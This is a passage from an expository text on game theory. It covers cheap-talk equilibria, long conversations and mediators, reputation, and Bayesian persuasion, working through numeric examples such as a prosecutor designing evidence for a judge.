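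Chen and colleagues propose a milder test, which they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if a speaker in the lowest state, ω = 0, does at least as well as it would if the listener knew the state. With b = 0.12, this speaker wants an action of 0.12. Babbling fails the test because it gives the speaker 0.5, which is further from 0.12 than the 0 a fully informed listener would choose. In the two-interval equilibrium the speaker gets 0.13, which is close enough to 0.12 to pass.

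In general, only the most informative equilibrium passes the test. A speaker at 0 prefers exposure if the midpoint of the lowest interval is more than 2b, which means that the interval is longer than 4b. By the formula for the shortest interval, this is exactly the condition for an equilibrium with one more interval to exist, so an equilibrium fails whenever a more informative one exists.

It is less obvious why a speaker at 0 should be able to reveal itself. Chen and colleagues offer several reasons. One relies on letting speakers prove that their state is no higher than some number, which seems harmless because speakers here want to seem higher than they are. They give the example of a committee that wants the public to think it deliberated for a long time. It can't prove that it worked the whole time behind closed doors, but the time of its announcement proves the longest it could have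 deliberated. Adding such proofs to the model eliminates every equilibrium that fails the test and creates no new ones.

Their other reasons come from small changes to the cheap-talk model. In one, there is a small chance that the speaker always tells the truth and a small chance that the listener believes whatever it hears. In the other, lying slightly lowers the speaker's payoff. As these chances or the penalty for lying shrink to zero, the equilibria approach one that passes the test, provided that speakers in higher states never send lower messages. With the penalty for lying, listeners must also respond to higher messages with higher actions. Without the condition on speakers, any equilibrium can survive the small chance of honesty in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions.

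Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same equilibrium by a different route. They assume that both sides consistently use a shared ordering of messages from low to high, and then let each side repeatedly adopt its best reply to the other's last strategy. With b = 0.05 and three messages, this process always ends with boundaries at 4/30 and 14/30, wherever it starts. Babbling does not last because, if the speaker always sends the middle message, the listener takes the unused low message as a sign of state 0 and the unused high one as a sign of state 1, and some speakers then gain by using them. If there are more messages than the equilibrium needs, all speakers end up exaggerating by using only the highest ones, and the listener allows for this.

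These arguments are fairly convincing for people who share a language and have some reason to take words at face value. They apply less well to a listener who has stopped treating a higher claim as evidence of a higher state. With such a listener, babbling is still an equilibrium, and the speaker cannot get out of it unless the listener changes too.

### Speakers who don't care about the truth

The interval equilibrium works because the speaker wants a higher action when the state is higher. A salesperson on commission, like A, wants the buyer's estimate to be high however good the product is, and so reveals nothing about a single quantity. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* shows that such a speaker can reveal something when they know about two or more quantities.

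Their example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal's seriousness is an independent number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network wants the audience to think both scandals are as serious as possible, whatever the truth. If it cares equally about the two, it can credibly say which is worse. The audience then estimates the seriousness of that scandal at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. These estimates add up to 1 whichever scandal the network names, so the network has no reason to lie.

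Now suppose the network gains four times as much from exaggerating scandal 1. If the audience still took its statement to mean "this one is worse", the network would always name scandal 1. Chakraborty and Harbaugh solve this by changing what the statement means. They represent the severity of the two scandals as a point in a square, draw a line through the square's centre, and let the network report only which side of the line the point is on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so the message that benefits the network more at the start benefits it less at the end. The network's gain from each message changes smoothly with the angle, so at some angle the two gains must be equal and the network has no reason to lie. A theorem from topology extends the argument to any number of issues, any continuous preferences and any prior that gives weight to all states.

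If the network plays up scandal 1, the audience estimates about 0.56 for scandal 1 and 0.26 for scandal 2. If it plays up scandal 2, the estimates are about 0.44 and 0.74. The audience discounts what the network says about scandal 1, its favourite, and takes the other message more seriously. The expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.026 for scandal 2, but only to 0.080 for scandal 1. So the listener learns more about the issue on which the speaker has less at stake.

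More detailed statements can reveal more. If the speaker's payoff is a weighted sum of the listener's estimates on N issues, Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that the speaker can reveal almost everything along N − 1 dimensions. The remaining dimension is the weighted sum itself. The listener's estimate of that sum never changes, because the speaker must be indifferent between all its messages. For example, a network that cares equally about both scandals can tell its audience a lot about which is worse but nothing about how bad they are in total.

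A seller can help both itself and a buyer by saying which of its products is better. Suppose a seller has two products, and a buyer has an outside option. The two qualities and the value of the outside option are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from either product and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which is better, the buyer expects 2/3 from that one and buys with probability 2/3. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) proves that with any number of products whose values are independent and follow the same distribution, naming the best one is the seller's most profitable use of cheap talk.

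Lipnowski and Ravid also find that a speaker may be believed about a single question if it makes its favourite message less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good, and is indifferent at exactly 3/4. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does. If the lawmaker trusted its advice completely, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

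In equilibrium, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. After a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker's probability that reform 2 is good is exactly 3/4, and the lawmaker passes it half the time. This gives the think tank an average payoff of 1, the same as it gets from recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes, so the think tank has no reason to change its recommendation. The residual disagreement about the probability that reform 2 is good falls from 0.25 without advice to 0.125 with it.

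A speaker with no interest in the truth can reveal more than one whose interests partly match the listener's. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns a fee on every trade and advises an investor whose current holding equals the average ideal holding. The broker wants a large trade but doesn't care whether the investor buys or sells, so in its best equilibrium it truthfully says whether the ideal holding is above or below the median. If the ideal holding is uniform between 0 and 1, the residual disagreement is 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the Crawford-Sobel speaker with a bias of 0.12.

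All of these equilibria are fragile because they require the speaker to be exactly indifferent. If the network privately has even a slight preference for naming scandal 1, it will name scandal 1 every time. Once its audience suspects that such preferences exist, the comparison is no longer informative. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton 2022) proves that in settings with finitely many states and actions, no informative equilibrium of this kind survives every small random variation in the speaker's preferences. A speaker that doesn't care about the state can always do just as well by ignoring it when choosing messages.

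Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that communication can survive some kinds of uncertainty about the speaker's preferences, for example if the speaker has one of a few known sets of preferences and knows about more issues than there are sets. That covers a salesperson who knows about three products and may secretly favour one of two companies, but it does not cover small private leanings of every possible kind. The Crawford-Sobel intervals are more robust because only a speaker exactly on a boundary is indifferent between two messages. At b = 0.12, a speaker at 0.10 strictly prefers the low message, and a slight change in its preferences would not alter that.

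A slight concern for the listener, or a slight dislike of lying, can give an indifferent speaker a reason to let its message depend on the truth. Barton finds that either one stabilises some of the fragile equilibria when there are two states, but not always when there are more. Concern for the listener can even end communication. In one of Barton's examples, a salesperson can persuade a customer only by sometimes leading the customer into a costly mistake. A salesperson who cares a little about the customer won't do that, so the only equilibrium left is babbling, which is worse for both.

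## Can a longer conversation or a mediator close the gap?

In the Crawford-Sobel model, the speaker sends only one message. Honest agents may also disagree after one announcement, but they reach agreement by continuing to exchange them. It isn't obvious that a longer conversation helps a biased speaker and its listener. The listener has no private information to contribute, and if only the speaker talks, it can plan all its messages in advance, so sending several is equivalent to sending one long message.

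*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. The other side has nothing to reveal but can contribute by sending random messages.

### Adding a lottery to the conversation

Suppose two sides agree to keep talking if their numbers match and to stop if they differ. Each side writes down 1 or 2, and they show their numbers at the same time. If either side picks at random with equal odds, the numbers match with probability 1/2 whatever the other side does, so neither can rig the result. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, and a similar procedure can produce any other odds. The speaker has to choose its words before it knows how the conversation will continue, so making a claim can carry a risk that it could not carry in a single-message exchange.

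Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, explains that long cheap talk alternates between two kinds of stage. In one, the speaker reveals something and the listener's beliefs change. The speaker must expect the same payoff from every message it might send in a given state, or it would send only the best one. In the other, the agents hold a lottery that is unrelated to the state, so their expected payoffs change but their beliefs do not. Aumann and Hart used this alternation to characterise everything that long cheap talk can achieve.

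The listener's estimate settles down for the same reason that Aaronson's honest agents need only a limited number of announcements. If honest agents still disagree, their next announcement reveals the gap and their estimates move again, but a speaker with a stake in the outcome can avoid revealing it. The conversation ends when the speaker has nothing credible left to say, and the speaker may still know much more than the listener at that point.

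Some outcomes require a conversation without a deadline. In Forges's example, an employer talks with a job candidate who privately knows which mix of tasks would suit them. Whatever their tastes, the candidate does much better if the two can talk for as long as they need than if they must stop after a fixed number of rounds. The conversation always ends, but nobody can say beforehand how many rounds it will take.

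### A conversation in two stages

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, built conversations of this kind for the Crawford-Sobel model. When states are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bias is b = 0.04, the speaker says whether the state is below or above 0.32. At the same time, the two sides hold a lottery with a 21% chance of "stop".

- If the speaker said "below", they ignore the lottery. The speaker says whether the state is below or above 0.08, and the listener's estimate is 0.04 or 0.20.
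- If the speaker said "above" and the lottery says "stop", the listener learns nothing more and estimates 0.66.
- If the speaker said "above" and the lottery lets them go on, the speaker says whether the state is below or above 0.58, and the listener estimates 0.45 or 0.79.

A speaker at 0.32 wants the listener to choose 0.36. It prefers 0.45 to 0.20, so without the lottery it and speakers slightly below it would say "above". The 21% risk of ending up at 0.66 makes "above" and "below" equally attractive to it. With a single message, only longer intervals at the top can offset the temptation to say "above". With the lottery, the risk offsets part of it, so the intervals can be more equal. Their lengths are 0.08, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.42, compared with 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49 for one message.

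Residual disagreement falls from 0.0132 to 0.0128, or by about 3%. The improvement is small because the lottery sometimes discards information that the speaker was willing to give.

Conversation makes more difference when the bias is larger. At b = 1/4 a single message conveys nothing, but a different two-stage conversation conveys some information. The speaker first says whether the state is "ordinary", between 0.08 and about 0.97, or "extreme". If it is ordinary, the conversation ends and the listener chooses 0.52. If it is extreme, a lottery ends the conversation with probability 0.56, in which case the listener chooses 0.31 without knowing which extreme it is. Otherwise the speaker says which extreme it is, and the listener chooses 0.04 for the low one or 0.98 for the high one.

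The last message is credible because the remaining states are far apart. A speaker at 0.08 wants 0.33, which is much closer to 0.04 than to 0.98. The lottery makes the first message credible too. A speaker at 0.9 wants 1.15 and would otherwise call the state extreme to claim the top end. Because the lottery means that doing so would probably lead to 0.31, the speaker admits the state is ordinary. In the best version of this conversation, residual disagreement is about 0.070, compared with 0.083 under babbling.

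In Krishna and Morgan's model, a two-way conversation conveys more than a single message for biases up to 1/√8 (about 0.354), except at isolated values such as 1/8, where a single message does as well. For biases between 1/4 and 0.354, a conversation can convey information even though a single message can't.

More rounds can help further. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) study conversations in which, at each step, at most one message and one lottery result lead to more talk. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, another round always improves the best conversation of this type. Above 1/√8, no conversation of this type conveys anything. But the extra rounds don't seem to add much. At b = 1/4, their three-round example also leaves a residual disagreement of about 0.07. They remark that most economists consider long cheap talk "admirable, but knife-edge", which is understandable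 given the precise odds these conversations need.

### The best a mediator can do

The speaker could instead report to a neutral mediator, who then recommends an action that the listener is free to ignore. A mediator could ask for the state and act out any conversation on the speaker's behalf, so no conversation can reduce disagreement more than the best mediator can. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that even with a mediator, residual disagreement can't fall below b(1 − b)/3 for a single decision in the evenly spread, squared-loss case.

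To see why, let D be the residual disagreement and L₀ the speaker's expected loss when the state is 0. The speaker's average loss over all states is D + b², as in the one-message case. It can also be calculated by starting from L₀ and following how the loss changes as the state rises. If the speaker can't gain by misreporting, the loss changes at the rate 2(ω + b − y), where y is the average action in state ω. Averaging over the states, and using the fact that the listener's action is always its best estimate, gives L₀ + b − 2D. The two results must be equal, so

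D = (b(1 − b) + L₀)/3.

The limit follows because L₀ can't be negative. An arrangement reaches it exactly when a speaker in state 0 always gets its preferred action, b. In the two-stage conversation at b = 0.04, that speaker gets the action 0.04, so no mediator can improve on that conversation.

For small biases, the limit is close to b/3, as it was with one message, so even the best mediator barely helps.

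| Bias b | One message | Two-stage conversation | Best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

### Why noise can help

The best mediator adds noise to the speaker's reports. A mediator who passed on every report, or left out the same details every time, wouldn't help here, because the speaker could do that alone.

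With b = 1/4 again, the mediator recommends 0.25 if the speaker reports a state below 1/6, and 0.583 otherwise. But one time in ten, the mediator ignores the report and recommends 0.25. The listener doesn't know when this happens. A recommendation of 0.25 usually means that the state is low, but the state may be high and the mediator may have ignored the report. The average state given that recommendation is exactly 0.25.

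Without the noise, the low recommendation would have to be 0.083, the midpoint between 0 and 1/6. A speaker at 1/6 wants 0.417, and would claim a higher state to get 0.583. The noise raises the low recommendation to 0.25, which is as close to 0.417 as 0.583 is, so the speaker has no reason to exaggerate. Some information is lost one time in ten, but without the noise no information would get through at all. At b = 0.04, the best mediator of this type needs to ignore only one report in 576.

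The speaker couldn't add this noise itself, because in a high state it prefers the high recommendation and would never keep a promise to occasionally send the low one.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that two rounds of unmediated talk do as well as the best mediator when the bias b is at most 1/8. When b is between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed maximum length does. To match the mediator, the listener would have to take action b for certain when the state is 0, and they show that the listener would then also take b in every state up to 2b. A speaker whose state is just below 2b wants an action of almost 3b. By pretending the state is above 2b, it can guarantee itself an action between 2b and b + 1/2, and it prefers any such action to b once b exceeds 1/8, so it would lie. The mediator avoids this problem by secretly mixing a few high states in with the low ones. A jointly controlled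 lottery can't do that, because the listener sees its result. Goltsman and colleagues suspect but have not proved that unlimited talk fails too.

When b is 1/2 or more, even a mediator can't improve on babbling. A mediator also can't help the seller-like agent A in the four-state example if A's gain is proportional to B's probability for the event. A's incentives are then the same in every state, so any arrangement must give B the same average probability whatever A knows. If B learned anything about the event, that average would be higher when A had favourable information, so B must learn nothing.

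Other speakers can benefit from communication even when the truth doesn't affect which actions they prefer. Forges presents an example by Salamanca with two states and four possible actions, in which the speaker ranks the actions the same way in both states. Without communication, the speaker's average payoff is 0 and the listener's is 3.6. A cheap-talk equilibrium raises these to 2 and 3.93, and a mediator raises them to 2.5 and 4.1.

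The mediator doesn't need to learn the speaker's secret. Forges proved that in games with finitely many states and actions, a single message can produce any outcome a mediator could if a device first gives each side a private instruction. The device picks the two instructions together at random, telling the speaker how to encode the state and the listener how to decode the message. The two sides must still trust whoever runs the device.

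### Changing what the listener or the speaker can do

The limit of b(1 − b)/3 assumes that the listener always chooses the best action for itself given what it has learned. The listener can do much better if it can commit to a different rule. Goltsman and colleagues also study arbitration, in which both sides must accept the outcome. For biases up to 1/2, the best rule for the listener lets the speaker choose any action up to 1 − b. At b = 0.04, the speaker then chooses exactly what it wants in every state below 0.92, and anyone who sees its choice can subtract 0.04 and learn the state. The speaker reveals almost everything because the listener can no longer use the information to choose a different action. The listener's average squared error in its action is about 0.0015, compared with 0.0128 under the best mediator.

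The limit also assumes that the speaker knows the state from the start. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015), the listener chooses, one step at a time, which test the speaker sees next. With the right sequence, the speaker reports each result truthfully, and the listener can learn the state as precisely as it likes over part of the range. Ivanov's *Dynamic learning and strategic communication* shows, in a related model, that a listener who chooses the speaker's experiments can obtain perfect information. This may work partly because a speaker who has seen only a coarse result can't exaggerate slightly, just as a speaker can't when the possible states are far apart.

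### Several decisions about the same state

So far the listener has made one decision, after all the talking. If it makes several, the earlier ones can serve as rewards.

Golosov, Skreta, Tsyvinski and Wilson (2014) stay close to Crawford and Sobel's model. One speaker knows a state that never changes, and in each of finitely many periods it sends a message to the same listener, who then acts. They show that the listener can learn the state completely. The speaker first groups the true state with distant ones and later says which is correct, somewhat as in Krishna and Morgan's second conversation. The listener has to choose early actions that make this worthwhile for the speaker, and does so because the speaker would otherwise reveal nothing more.

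Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2011), in *Communication and Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion for an organisation with an endless line of managers. The state is either 0 or 1 and never changes. Each manager gets one imperfect signal of it, makes one decision and sends a message to later managers. Managers care about both their own and later decisions, but each bears an extra burden from their own action, so each chooses a lower action than their predecessors would like. If everyone reported honestly, the organisation would eventually learn the state, but in equilibrium it never does, however small the conflict and however much managers care about the future.

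Managers stop reporting honestly when the organisation is nearly certain of the state. Suppose it gives state 1 a probability of 0.95, and signals are right 70% of the time. A signal of 0 should lower the probability to 0.89, and a signal of 1 should raise it to 0.98. Suppose also that each manager has a bias that makes them act 0.1 below their own probability, and ignore what later managers find out for themselves. A manager who has seen a 0 wants the next manager's action to be 0.89. An honest report leads to 0.79 and a false one to 0.88, so the manager reports a 1. The next manager expects this and ignores the report. As certainty grows, a single signal changes beliefs less while the bias stays the same size, so eventually the bias outweighs the signal.

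In Golosov and colleagues' model, one speaker knows everything and meets the same listener again, so each can react to what the other did, while in the model with a line of managers, each person holds one weak signal, speaks once and leaves. Later managers can't tell whether earlier ones told the truth, because they see neither the earlier signals nor the actions.

Anderlini and colleagues also compare public messages, which all later managers hear, with private ones, which only the next manager hears. With public messages, the organisation can become only so certain before all further messages are uninformative. If managers are patient enough and their bias is small enough relative to the quality of their signals, private messages can bring the organisation arbitrarily close to full learning, which public messages can't do when the signals are not too precise. Private messages work better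 because each manager can filter what they pass on, much as a mediator does. An actual mediator who hears every manager's report and recommends every action makes full learning possible at any level of patience, again if the bias is small enough.

### The threat of future distrust

A speaker who expects to be asked about many different matters has a reputation to lose. Suppose a new state arises in each period, and both sides learn the state after each decision. The listener can then say that it will believe the speaker until it catches a lie, and never after that.

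In theory, this threat is strong. With b = 0.12, a lie can reduce the speaker's loss by at most b², or 0.0144, while babbling adds 0.083 to that loss in every later period. That is enough to keep the speaker honest if it gives each period at least 15% of the weight of the one before. The listener then learns every state and always takes its own best action.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that the listener would carry out the threat of permanent babbling. Babbling hurts the listener too, so after a lie both sides would prefer to forget it and start again. A parent who catches a child lying doesn't want to ignore everything the child says from then on. If the speaker expects to be forgiven, the threat doesn't deter lying.

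They therefore require that the agreement never lead to a situation that both sides would want to swap for another one in the same agreement. This rules out the listener's ideal outcome. A listener who already gets the best possible payoff can only lose by punishing the speaker, so both would want to cancel the punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the listener can't even come close to its ideal payoff, however patient the two sides are.

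The two agents can sustain a compromise in which the speaker tells the truth and the listener chooses an action between its own ideal and the speaker's. Because the listener gives something up in this compromise, a punishment can hurt the speaker without hurting the listener, who then has no reason to call it off. In the Crawford-Sobel case, the compromise always favours the listener at least slightly. A larger bias lowers the listener's best sustainable payoff, but that payoff stays better than babbling however large the bias is.

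The listener compromises on its actions, not on its beliefs. Because the speaker is truthful, the two sides agree completely about the state, even though the listener then acts on a different number. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's main example, a minister who depends on one permanent official for advice may learn everything the official knows by regularly conceding part of what the official wants.

This works only if the listener discovers lies, since it can't punish a lie it doesn't know about. Kivinen and Kuzmics's main results hold if both sides see the state, the message and the action after each round. Two people arguing about a single question that nobody will ever settle have no such record.

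## What if the speaker chooses which evidence is gathered?

A speaker whom the listener has little reason to believe can still influence the listener by choosing what to investigate. Drug companies design the trials of their own products, and lobbyists commission studies. If the design is public and the speaker must report any result, the listener can rely on the result without trusting the speaker. Game theorists call this Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

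The judge and the prosecutor both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He doesn't know the truth either, but he chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to question. The law requires him to report the full result.

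Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the test flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

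If the test flagged any more innocent people, the probability of guilt after a flag would fall below 0.5 and the judge would acquit everyone. If it flagged fewer, the prosecutor would lose convictions. (At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts. Flagging very slightly fewer innocent people would give her a definite reason to.)

### Finding the best test

A rational listener's posteriors must average to her prior, because if she expected the evidence to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it already. The judge's posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages to her prior of 0.3.

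Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it. The probability that the test gives a certain result in a certain state is the state's posterior after that result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the state's prior. For an innocent defendant, the probability of a flag is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The prosecutor can therefore choose posteriors directly, and the best choice can be found on a graph with the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 below a probability of 0.5 and 1 from there on. A test that leads to two posteriors gives the prosecutor a weighted average of the payoffs at those two points, which equals the height at the prior of the straight line joining them. The prosecutor wants the line that is highest at the prior of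 0.3. That line runs from a payoff of 0 at probability 0 to a payoff of 1 at probability 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

Repeating this for every prior gives the smallest concave function that is never below the payoff. (A function is concave if no straight line between two points on its graph passes above it.) In this example, the function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. A speaker gains from running a test wherever this function is higher than the payoff.

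In cheap talk, the prosecutor would have to be indifferent between his messages, so only level lines would be available. No level line helps him at 0.3, because every posterior below 0.3 gives him 0. Lipnowski and Ravid use a different function for this case, the quasiconcave envelope, which can fill in a dip in the payoff but can't smooth out a step.

In the example with two reforms, the think tank's average payoff was 1 with cheap talk. If it committed to the same pattern of recommendations, its average payoff would be 5/3, because the lawmaker could then follow every recommendation of the think tank's favourite reform instead of half of them.

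How much a committed speaker reveals depends on how its preferences vary with the truth, and much less on how far they are from the listener's. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a politician who sets a policy equal to her best estimate of the ideal one, and a lobbyist whose preferred policy is a weighted average of the ideal one and a fixed extreme. The lobbyist does best to commission a study that reveals everything if the ideal policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. This is true however extreme the fixed policy is.

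The same holds for the Crawford-Sobel speaker, whose preferred action moves one for one with the truth. If it could commit, it would reveal everything, however large its bias.

### Agreement with little learned

The prosecutor and the judge start from the same prior and see the same public result, so their posteriors are equal and common knowledge, as Aumann's theorem requires. But because their goals conflict, the prosecutor chooses an investigation from which they both learn little.

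| What the prosecutor does | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Judge's expected squared error | Residual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no test | 0% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Runs the test that suits him best | 60% | 70% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Runs a test that reveals the truth | 30% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Already knows the truth, and the judge ignores him | 0% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The prosecutor's favourite test reduces the squared error in the judge's estimate of guilt from 0.21 to 0.15, but it doesn't improve her verdicts, which are right 70% of the time with or without it. Out of 100 defendants, the test clears 40 innocent people whom she would have acquitted anyway, and it leads her to convict 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty.

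When the speaker knew the truth, residual disagreement measured exactly what the listener was missing, but with a public test it is zero however little the test reveals. Dialogue wouldn't help, since after a flag both would keep announcing 0.5. The prosecutor has arranged this, whereas the people with two coins were stuck at 1/2 by an accident of the problem. An outsider who sees two parties with opposed interests agree would therefore learn more by asking who designed the evidence and what else it could have shown.

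A judge who is harder to convince gets better evidence. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.75, the best test for the prosecutor would flag 40 defendants in 100, of whom 30 would be guilty, and her squared error would fall to 0.075. If she convicted at 0.4, he could flag 75, and her error would be 0.18. The lower threshold brings her preferences closer to the prosecutor's, but she learns less from the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out more generally that bringing preferences closer together can either raise or lower the amount of information a speaker provides.

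### What happens without commitment

Suppose the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty and can say what he likes. He would then call every innocent defendant guilty, not just three in seven. Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that the judge would ignore him and always acquit. Commitment helps the prosecutor because it makes him clear the other four in seven innocent defendants.

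They also show that, for almost all preferences with finitely many states and actions, commitment is valuable exactly when the speaker's best test involves chance, as the prosecutor's does. If the best test sorts the states into groups without using chance, the speaker can do equally well with cheap talk. With two actions and many states, cheap talk does as well as commitment for about a quarter of all possible pairs of preferences.

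Commitment sometimes has a legal or institutional basis. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

Where no such rule exists, a public record of past reports may be enough. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) assume that the listener can check only how often the speaker sends each message. A prosecutor who has to flag 60% of defendants gains nothing by flagging the wrong ones, because he doesn't care which ones the judge convicts. Any disclosure policy is credible for such a speaker. But in their model, a seller of used goods who cares about quality can't credibly reveal anything useful, although he would reveal everything if he could fully commit to a disclosure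 policy.

The speaker might also run further tests in secret and show only the results it likes. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find that this needn't matter if the first test is public and leaves the speaker with nothing more to gain. The prosecutor is in this position, because no further result can get a cleared defendant convicted and the judge already convicts the flagged ones. But if the judge also imposed heavier sentences when guilt was more certain, and the prosecutor preferred those, he would be tempted to keep testing flagged defendants and report only the damning results. If the judge doesn't know how many extra tests he can run, her suspicion can leave him worse off than he would be with commitment. If she knows the number, he can prove he is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and showing her all the results.

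In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) also drop the assumption that testing is public. A seller's product is good with probability 0.5, and a buyer adopts it if they think the probability that it is good is at least 0.75. The seller secretly repeats a test as many times as it can and shows the buyer one result, which it can't fake. Suppose that after each test there is a 50% chance that the seller can't run another. In equilibrium, each test always passes a good product and passes a bad one 20% of the time. If the seller had run only one test, a pass would raise the probability that the product is good to 0.83, but the buyer knows that the seller may have run several, and so settles on 0.75. The buyer adopts the product two times in three, as often as under full commitment.

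The buyer's beliefs are distributed just as they would be after the best public test, but the two sides no longer agree. A seller who has seen one fail and one pass knows that the product is bad, while the buyer, who sees only the pass, still puts the probability that it is good at 0.75. Averaged over all cases, the disagreement is about 0.078, compared with zero for the public test. So the speaker can be just as persuasive without commitment, but the two sides agree less.

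### Two experts whose reports the listener can compare

A second expert can make commitment unnecessary. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), two experts with the same goals each choose a test, see its result privately and send the listener a cheap-talk report. If both choose the same test, they see the same result, so conflicting reports show that at least one of them lied.

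With two prosecutors, the judge can convict only when both report a flag. Neither prosecutor can then get a conviction by lying alone about a clear result, and neither wants to prevent a conviction after a flag. Both therefore report truthfully, and the judge convicts 60% of the time.

Lies are harder to deter when the experts would like to misreport every result. In the paper's example, the prior is 0.45 and the best test for the experts moves it to 0.3 or 0.6. After either result, the experts would prefer the action that the listener takes after the other one. When the reports conflict, the listener doesn't know which expert lied, so can't tailor the punishment to what the liar knew. But at a probability of 0.4, the listener is willing to take a middle action that the experts like less than the honest outcome after either result. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a punishment always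 exists for the experts' favourite test, whatever their payoffs, but it may not exist for other tests. In the same example, the experts wouldn't truthfully report a test that revealed the state, because the actions the listener would take after an honest report are already the worst ones for them.

The experts' goals can differ somewhat. In the Crawford-Sobel setting, full revelation is an equilibrium when one expert has bias b and the other has any smaller bias in the same direction. If their reports conflict, the listener assumes the state is 0 and acts on that, which neither expert wants because both prefer actions above the truth.

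The listener benefits less reliably than the experts do. In the equilibrium, the experts get the evidence they would have chosen, which may be useless for the listener's decision. But Atakan and colleagues show that, for almost every prior, if the experts gain from persuasion, the listener also gains in some equilibrium. A bigger weakness is that the argument covers only one liar at a time. If two prosecutors agreed beforehand to report a flag in every case, they would never contradict each other, and both would gain as long as the judge trusted them.

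### When the priors differ

A public test doesn't produce agreement if the two sides start from different priors. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. Each knows the other's prior. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 and expects 1.1, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 and expects 1.7.

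The politician can expect to raise the bureaucrat's effort with a pilot study, even though she already thinks he is too optimistic. A study that revealed the benefit would, in her view, lower his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can run one that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his estimate falls to 1.5, and if not, it rises to 1.83. He thinks the second result has a probability of 0.6, while she thinks it has a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8.

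After that second result, the politician's estimate is about 1.06. The gap between them has grown from 0.6 before the study to about 0.78, although both saw the same evidence and updated correctly. All of this is common knowledge, which Aumann's theorem allows when the priors differ.

Each side can also work out the other's posterior exactly. Alonso and Câmara prove that, after any public test whose workings both sides understand, one side's posterior is the other's reweighted by the ratio of their priors. After the second result, the politician's posterior is 0.944 for a benefit of 1 and 0.056 for a benefit of 2. Multiplying these by the ratios of the bureaucrat's prior to the politician's, 0.10/0.85 and 0.50/0.05, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the bureaucrat's posterior of 1/6 and 5/6. The test can therefore change both posteriors, but it can't remove the original difference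 unless it settles the question.

Alonso and Câmara show that when the speaker and listener have different priors, the speaker expects to gain from running some test for almost every pair of priors, if there are at least three states, the listener's action equals the expected state, and the speaker's payoff varies smoothly with that action. This holds even if the speaker's payoff is exactly the opposite of the listener's. Such a speaker would reveal nothing useful if they shared a prior, but when their priors differ, both can expect to gain from the same test, much as two people with different opinions can both be pleased with a bet.

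### Several listeners who see different evidence

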